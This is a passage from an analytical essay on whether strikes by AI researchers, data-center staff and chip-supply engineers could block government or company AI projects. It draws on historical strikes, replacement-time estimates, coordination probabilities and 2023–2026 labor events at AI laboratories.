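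Stockpiling had therefore extended the buffer from weeks to at least a year. A stockpile helps only if the employer can reach it and still has people to use it. In 1972, some of the coal was out of reach. Northern Ireland's power stations also had coal when their workers walked out, but it ran down fairly quickly, and the managers and technicians who remained could run only part of the system.

### Why some governments gave way

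| Strike | Strikers | Lowest output | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 1974 | Perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 power workers, then many thousands of others | About a third of normal electricity | 14 days | Executive fell |
| Iran, 1978–79 | About 37,000 oil workers | Under a tenth of normal oil production | About four months, with a partial return | Monarchy fell |
| United States, 1981 | About 13,000 | Roughly half of flights at the busiest airports | No formal return | 11,345 dismissed |
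| Venezuela, 2002–03 | 18,000 or more at PDVSA | Under a tenth of normal oil production | Two months | Chávez stayed |
| Spain, 2010 | Most of those on duty, from a total of 2,300 | Almost no flights | About a day | Controllers returned |

The size of the group doesn't separate the winners from the losers, and neither does the fall in output. Spain's controllers stopped nearly everything and lost within a day. Venezuela's oil production fell about as far as Iran's, yet one ruler survived and the other fled. The other four measures explain more:

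| Strike | Outside pool | Replacement time | Buffer | Ability to act together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | Too few military technicians | Longer than the strike | Almost none | Strong in power stations, enforced by paramilitaries elsewhere |
| Iran | A few navy technicians | Longer than the strike | Weeks | Strong, as part of a revolution |
| United States | Supervisors, non-strikers, military controllers | Days for a reduced service, up to ten years for full staffing | None | Strong, but alone |
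| Venezuela | Retirees, loyal staff, substitute crews | Two to five months for most production | Weeks, longer with imports | Strong among managers, weak among manual workers |
| Spain | A few military controllers | Not tested | None | Collapsed under threat |

The two governments that fell could not restore enough output without the strikers. The United States and Venezuela could, mostly by using staff who didn't join the strike. In all five cases, soldiers did only a small part of the skilled work. They were more useful for guarding sites, moving fuel and making strikers return.

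Emergency powers alone did not decide the outcome of these strikes. The British government declared an emergency in Northern Ireland on the fifth day, but the Executive still fell nine days later. Emergency powers worked in Spain because the controllers obeyed. In Iran, soldiers could occupy an oilfield but could not make a hostile workforce run it for long.

Wider support made it harder to recruit replacements, made harsh measures riskier for the government, and gave strikers reason to believe others would join them. In Venezuela, both sides had millions of supporters, and the army stayed with Chávez.

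The last difference is how much the ruler was prepared to lose. Isaac and colleagues describe an employer's choice as a comparison of costs. It makes sense to bring in replacements if

*R* < *D* + *C*

where *R* is the cost of using replacements, *D* is the cost of the disruption they would prevent, and *C* is the cost of giving the strikers what they want. Suppose replacements would cost $5 billion and prevent $2 billion of disruption. An employer facing a pay claim worth $1 billion should settle, because 5 is more than 2 + 1. A president whom the strikers want to remove from office would put *C* far above $3 billion and fight on.

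By this reasoning, strikers who threaten a ruler's survival should expect the hardest resistance. That fits Chávez, who could hardly compromise on his own resignation. It also fits London's weak defense of the Executive in 1974, since the British government could survive without it. But the formula assumes that replacements exist, and the Shah, whose survival was also at stake, had run out of people who would carry out his orders.

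### Why these cases are a poor guide to the odds

Two of these five strikes succeeded, but that 40% rate can't be generalized to small strategic groups as a whole. People remember these strikes because a government fell or a president dismissed thousands of workers at once, and few people write books about strikes that ended in a small compromise.

Protestant groups in Northern Ireland called political stoppages before the 1974 strike and several more after it. Melaugh notes that most of them failed or achieved little. Anyone who studied only the 1974 strike would overestimate how easily the power workers could bring down a government.

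Looking only at strikes also leaves out workers who won without striking. If Moody is right about Perrone's results, the most powerful workers often get what they want by threatening to stop work. A government may also drop a plan because it expects trouble, even if nobody has made a threat. Strikes are more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win, which means at least one of them is wrong.

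The statistics from the 1880s avoid some of these problems because they include ordinary strikes as well as famous ones. But most of those strikers wanted better pay or working conditions from a private company, and they could win part of what they asked for. The 53% success rate doesn't measure how often a few hundred specialists could stop a government's policy, and nobody has compiled a comparable list of such attempts.

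## Whether these workers could act as a political veto

A group has a political veto if it can stop a decision by withholding its work. Earlier strikes suggest that this works only if the employer can't replace the workers in time and they stay on strike together until the losses become serious. The table compares AI's workforces on the five measures. Most entries are rough estimates, and the replacement times for contractors, builders and CUDA engineers are little more than guesses.

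| Workforce | Size | Outside pool | Replacement time | Buffer | Ability to act together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model staff at one laboratory | 900–2,400 | Rivals' staff | About 10 months for a new team | Weeks for the next model, years for the current one | Some: letters and a union drive |
| Leading researchers at all laboratories | 150–650 | Their junior colleagues | Up to 3–4 years | Same as above | Weak: they work for rivals |
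| Annotators and expert contractors | Unknown | Very large | Days to months | Long | Very weak |
| Permanent staff at one large data center | 300–1,000 | Large | Days for essential posts, 12 weeks for routine repairs | Weeks to months | Untested |
| Builders at one data center | Up to 9,000 | Large | Weeks to months | None for new buildings | Strong unions, but often no-strike promises |
| Nvidia's designers of one chip generation | A few thousand | Rivals' designers | About 32 months | About 12 months | Untested |
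| CUDA engineers | A few thousand | Small | A year or more | Years on old chips, little on new ones | Untested |
| TSMC's leading-edge staff | 35,000–55,000 | Small | 2–4 years | 1–3 months | Untested |
| ASML's EUV service engineers | 2,000–4,000 | Small, apart from colleagues | 1–3 years | 2–8 months until half of EUV capacity is gone | Untested |
| ASML's EUV researchers and factory staff | 8,000–13,000 | Very small | 5–10 years | A year or more | Untested |

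None of these groups scores well on every measure. Leading researchers are few, but they work for companies that compete with one another. TSMC and ASML have no real competitors in their most advanced work, but they employ thousands of specialists. For most of the groups, there is no evidence about whether they could act together for a political purpose.

### Three things a strike might try to stop

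Suppose a government is using a model to watch its opponents, and the workers who build and run it want to shut it down by refusing to work. Researchers can't, because the model runs without them. Data-center technicians have a better chance, though still not a good one. If managers and staff from other sites can cover the essential posts within a week, and the equipment can run untended for four weeks, the service continues uninterrupted. But if a cooling pump fails on the first day, the site might be down for a week.

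The remote engineers who maintain the control software could do more harm. If the software began to fail one month after they left and their replacements needed four months to learn it, the service would be unreliable for three months. An engineer could also shut down the servers before leaving, but that would be sabotage, and an operator with backups could undo much of the damage.

A strike is more promising as a way to delay the next frontier model. If a company takes 10 months to assemble a new team, and the loss of the old one starts to affect its work after about a month, it falls 10 − 1 = 9 months behind. Its chief executive would have to take that threat seriously. The rest of the world might hardly notice, because other laboratories would release their own models in the meantime.

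If leading researchers everywhere refused to work, replacing them could take three to four years, and the delay might last about as long. Researchers in China would have to refuse too. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind when it released V4, so it could reach the level where the American and British laboratories had stopped in about that time. It might then slow down, since it would have less of other people's work to learn from.

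The longest delays are in the growth of computing capacity. If all of TSMC's fab staff in Taiwan walked out, the world would lose between 24 − 3 = 21 and 48 − 1 = 47 months of their output of advanced chips. If ASML's service engineers walked out, replacing them would take 12 to 36 months. Half the EUV machines would stop within two to eight months, and stocks of finished chips would last another one to three months. Severe shortages would then last between 12 − 11 = 1 and 36 − 3 = 33 months, or less if ASML's researchers and factory staff did some of the repairs.

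So the workers who take longest to replace could hold back the AI of the late 2020s and 2030s, but they could do little to stop what a government is doing with AI now.

### The arguments for and against a veto

People who think a veto is possible argue that the necessary workers and suppliers are scarce. Perhaps 150 people in the world could lead the training of a frontier model, and the hardware depends on dominant suppliers such as ASML, Zeiss and TSMC. Opponents of an AI project would therefore only need to stop work by one such group of workers or at one such supplier, not across the whole industry. In several cases, the workers would take so long to replace that an employer might give in before anyone stopped work.

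The argument for a veto combines two features that no actual workforce has together: the leading researchers' small number and ASML's lack of competitors. The 150 leading researchers are spread over many laboratories, so if those at one laboratory leave, the other laboratories can continue. A monopoly such as ASML has no competitor to take over its work, but stopping it would take far more than 150 people.

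Smaller groups inside the monopolies, such as ASML's EUV service engineers, come closest to being an exception. But a strike by these engineers would take months to affect chip buyers, and the engineers would have to go without pay until then. Most technicians could not afford to do that, though many of Anthropic's staff could.

A skeptic would add that strikers can't take back a finished model. Anyone who has downloaded DeepSeek's V4 can run it whatever DeepSeek's staff do. A model nobody improves does lose value as rivals release better ones, but that threatens a company that sells AI far more than a ministry that is satisfied with its current model.

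The staff also live in different countries, under different labor laws and governments. An engineer in Hsinchu has little reason to give up a salary to protest an American surveillance program, especially when doing so could damage Taiwan's most important industry. If workers elsewhere refused to work, Chinese laboratories would probably continue, and China would probably keep trying to build its own EUV machine.

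A strike need not be worldwide to stop one government. The Pentagon is very unlikely to give classified work to DeepSeek, so if the staff of every American laboratory refused to do it, good researchers in China would not help the Pentagon. But if the staff of only some laboratories refused, the Pentagon could turn to another American company.

Both sides expect AI to weaken the workers' position. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues for staff power and warns that automated research could start to make AI researchers obsolete within a year, and that they may never have this much leverage again.

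These workers could not switch off models that are already deployed. There is a good case that they could delay one company's next model, provided that most of the key people at that company took part. Stopping every company would be much harder.

### The chance that five laboratories all stop

The next frontier model will appear unless every laboratory that can build it stops. Suppose there are five, and the staff of each decide independently, with a probability of 0.5 that they stop work. The chance that all five stop is

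0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. The result is still poor when each group is quite likely to stop:

| Probability that each laboratory stops | Chance that all five stop |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 77% |

For an even chance that all five stop, each would need a probability of about 0.87. With ten laboratories, even 0.9 gives only 35%.

But the staff of different laboratories read the same news and know one another, so their decisions would not be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an incident so alarming that each laboratory's staff then stop with a probability of 0.9. Without such an incident, the probability is 0.1. Each laboratory still stops half the time, as before, but the chance that all five stop is now

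0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

That is nearly ten times as high, although no single laboratory has become more likely to stop.

Staff can also deliberately link their decisions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down, but a laboratory that slows down alone risks defeat. If the staff of all five laboratories promised to stop only once the other four had promised the same, no group would have to stop alone. If that raised each group's probability of stopping from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance that all five stop would rise from 3% to 59%. However, one group's refusal would release the other four from their promise.

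Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a new model design that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's staff might refuse to build it, and Sam Altman might answer that Anthropic would then build it first. If Anthropic's staff had also promised to refuse, he could no longer make that argument. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that Meta or DeepSeek could still build it.

Such promises only work if people know about them. In a February 2026 open letter opposing the Pentagon's demands, Google and OpenAI employees accused officials of trying to divide the companies. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

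Companies have trouble making such agreements themselves. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside the laboratories that working together on safety could bring antitrust investigations. According to Astral Codex Ten, agreements between unions would attract less scrutiny, though a joint refusal with a purely political aim might be on the edge of what the law allows.

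A shared supplier changes the calculation much more. If all five laboratories depended on one company, and its staff had a 50% chance of stopping work, the chance of stopping all five would be 50% instead of 3%. Even a 20% chance would be six times as high as the chance when relying on the laboratories' own staff. If two suppliers could each serve all five laboratories, both would have to stop, and at 50% each the chance would fall to 25%. TSMC comes closest to being a single shared supplier, since it makes chips for Nvidia and several of its competitors. But 50% is surely far too high for a political strike by tens of thousands of people in Taiwan, and the laboratories could keep training models on the chips they already had.

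Staff also have to coordinate inside each company. Suppose that stopping work at a laboratory requires at least 111 of its 150 senior researchers to strike. If each joined independently with a probability of 50%, the chance of reaching 111 would be far below one in a million. With a probability of 80%, it would be about 97%. In a group of this size, individual differences mostly cancel out, so success depends on whether the average probability of joining is above or below 74%. An organizer who raised that average from 70% to 80% would improve the chance of stopping the work far more than one who raised it from 40% to 50%.

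### Two letters

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The number of signatures rose from about 500 at the outset to more than 700 by that afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), and many people probably signed because they saw their colleagues doing it. The board was ready to test the threat, but Altman returned within days, before it was tested. The episode is the best evidence that staff at a frontier laboratory can act together very quickly and almost unanimously. But these employees had unusual help. Microsoft had promised a job to everyone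 who wanted one, and investors were on their side. They were also supporting their chief executive, whereas staff trying to stop a chief executive can't expect him to help them organise. A former director testified in 2026 that the board had heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatures that evening, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. The total soon passed 1,200. Unlike the 2023 letter, it brought together people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies, but it asked for far less. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research, and did not ask any company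 to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. The signers disagreed about what should come next. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberately slowing AI might do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

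### Why a signature is not a strike

The July signers were a small minority at each company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces a count that divides signatures by LinkedIn employee counts, giving 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. LinkedIn probably overstates staff numbers at Anthropic and OpenAI, as Revelio's profile-based estimates do. Anthropic's S-1 implies about 4,480 employees at the end of July, so its 546 signers were about 12% of the staff. OpenAI had perhaps 4,500 to 6,000 employees, so its 350 signers were 6% to 8%.

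Some of the signers were senior researchers, but the list also includes a recruiter and an account executive. Even if all 546 signers at Anthropic worked on models and went on strike, at least 554 model staff would remain (1,100 − 546). That should be enough to build a new frontier model, unless the strikers included nearly everyone with one essential skill. If only one in five signers was willing to strike, Anthropic would lose about 109 people.

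Signing is also much less risky than striking. American law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, but they lose that protection if they strike for a purely political aim. Employers can also permanently replace strikers. Astral Codex Ten argues that these risks hardly matter to top researchers, because a company would hurt itself badly by firing dozens of them.

AI companies can still fire a few of these workers. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it was not punishing them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Whatever the reason for the firings, an organizer at OpenAI now has to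 consider that a security officer might ask to see their phone.

A strike also needs a demand that the strikers agree on. In November, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought all training of new models should stop, while others were confident that people would always be able to control AI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026). Both groups could have signed the July letter, but they could hardly strike for the same demand.

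DeepMind's London staff may come closer to having a veto. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), they were due to vote in an official election on whether a union should negotiate for all 1,200 of them. The organizers want a contract that lets staff refuse projects on ethical grounds, including some military and surveillance work. Such a contract would be stronger than a letter, because staff could refuse without risking their jobs. Google could still give the work to its staff in other countries.

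By September, security guards had gone further toward a strike than anyone else at AI companies' offices. About 14,000 guards at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies authorized a strike that month, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They already had a union, but they are far easier to replace than researchers.

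### Stopping a company head and stopping a government

Researchers can have influence without striking, because a chief executive who wants a new model soon needs them and can't force them to work. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees also told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI to stop resisting regulation. The company has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent audit bill in California. It is hard to say how much influence the staff had, because OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology, and its executives also had to consider the public's growing hostility to AI.

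Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that one reason executives listen is fear that staff will decide their company is one of the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire good people. Employees can resign separately, so this threat doesn't require the coordination of a strike. It works less well against an owner who is willing to lose his old team, as Elon Musk was at xAI.

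A government has more options because it can switch companies, as the Pentagon did when it moved Project Maven from Google to Palantir. In early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 from OpenAI signed the letter opposing the Pentagon's terms, and more than 600 at Google later asked their chief executive to refuse classified work. Google, OpenAI and five other companies still agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI in classified settings for "any lawful use", as Lovely recounts.

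The calculation for the five laboratories applies here too, and it favors the government because the Pentagon needs only one company to agree. If the staff at each of seven companies independently had a 50% chance of blocking such a deal, the chance that all seven would block it would be less than 1%.

Governments can also punish a company that refuses. When Anthropic insisted on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration labeled it a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for companies tied to hostile governments. Later that year, according to Nolan, Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. So the government used existing law to take deployed models out of use, which no group of workers in the table could easily do.

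The staff still have some influence over the state. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon, and an unnamed source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. The government also came to depend more on Anthropic after it learned what the company's Mythos model could do in hacking. A government that wants the best model every year needs the goodwill of the people who build it. Staff have the most influence when their chief executive agrees with them, because then the government can't wait for management to win the argument and has to find another company.

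### Whether they should have this power

If a veto worked, a few hundred highly paid people could stop something that an elected government had decided to do, and voters could not remove them. They might also be wrong, or be protecting their own shares. According to thezvi, Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, argues that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI progress, rather than individual laboratories. That argument seems to apply to a laboratory's staff as much as to its management.

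The events of 2023 should also worry people who hope that staff will restrain reckless executives. OpenAI's board was meant to hold the company to its charitable mission, and the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. The staff may have been right to overrule them, since the board did little to explain itself, but the one time nearly a whole laboratory acted together, it gave power back to the chief executive.

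On the other hand, the heads of AI companies already make these decisions, and nobody elected them either. Taking away the staff's ability to refuse would leave more power with a few executives. People also normally have a right not to help with something they think is seriously wrong. For example, we don't usually ask a doctor who refuses to take part in torture to show that most voters agree.

The argument is even stronger if a president or a company head is trying to take power illegally. In that case there may be no working democratic process to defer to, and Sharp recommended refusing to help. Workers who had given up the ability to refuse in ordinary times could probably not organize a refusal on short notice.

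Whether a refusal is justified depends largely on what the workers refuse to do. Refusing to build a surveillance tool seems easy to justify, because elected officials can still look for someone else to build it and defend the project in public. It seems very hard to justify letting a model that hospitals depend on fail, and refusing to return until the government changes an unrelated policy, because that would harm patients who have no say in the dispute. A strike to stop all new frontier models falls somewhere in between. It would deny people the benefits of better AI, but it could also protect people everywhere who never agreed to take the risk.

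A public body with the power to stop a dangerous model would weaken the case for relying on staff to do it. By July 2026 the heads of three laboratories had each proposed one, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release at once, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, and Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States. Wiblin criticizes a draft federal bill that Anthropic later circulated, under which the government could halt training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved the case and a single court in Washington agreed. The order would expire after 45 days, and states would lose their power to stop a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government's power is that hard to use, staff who think their next model is dangerous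 will have a stronger justification for refusing to build it.
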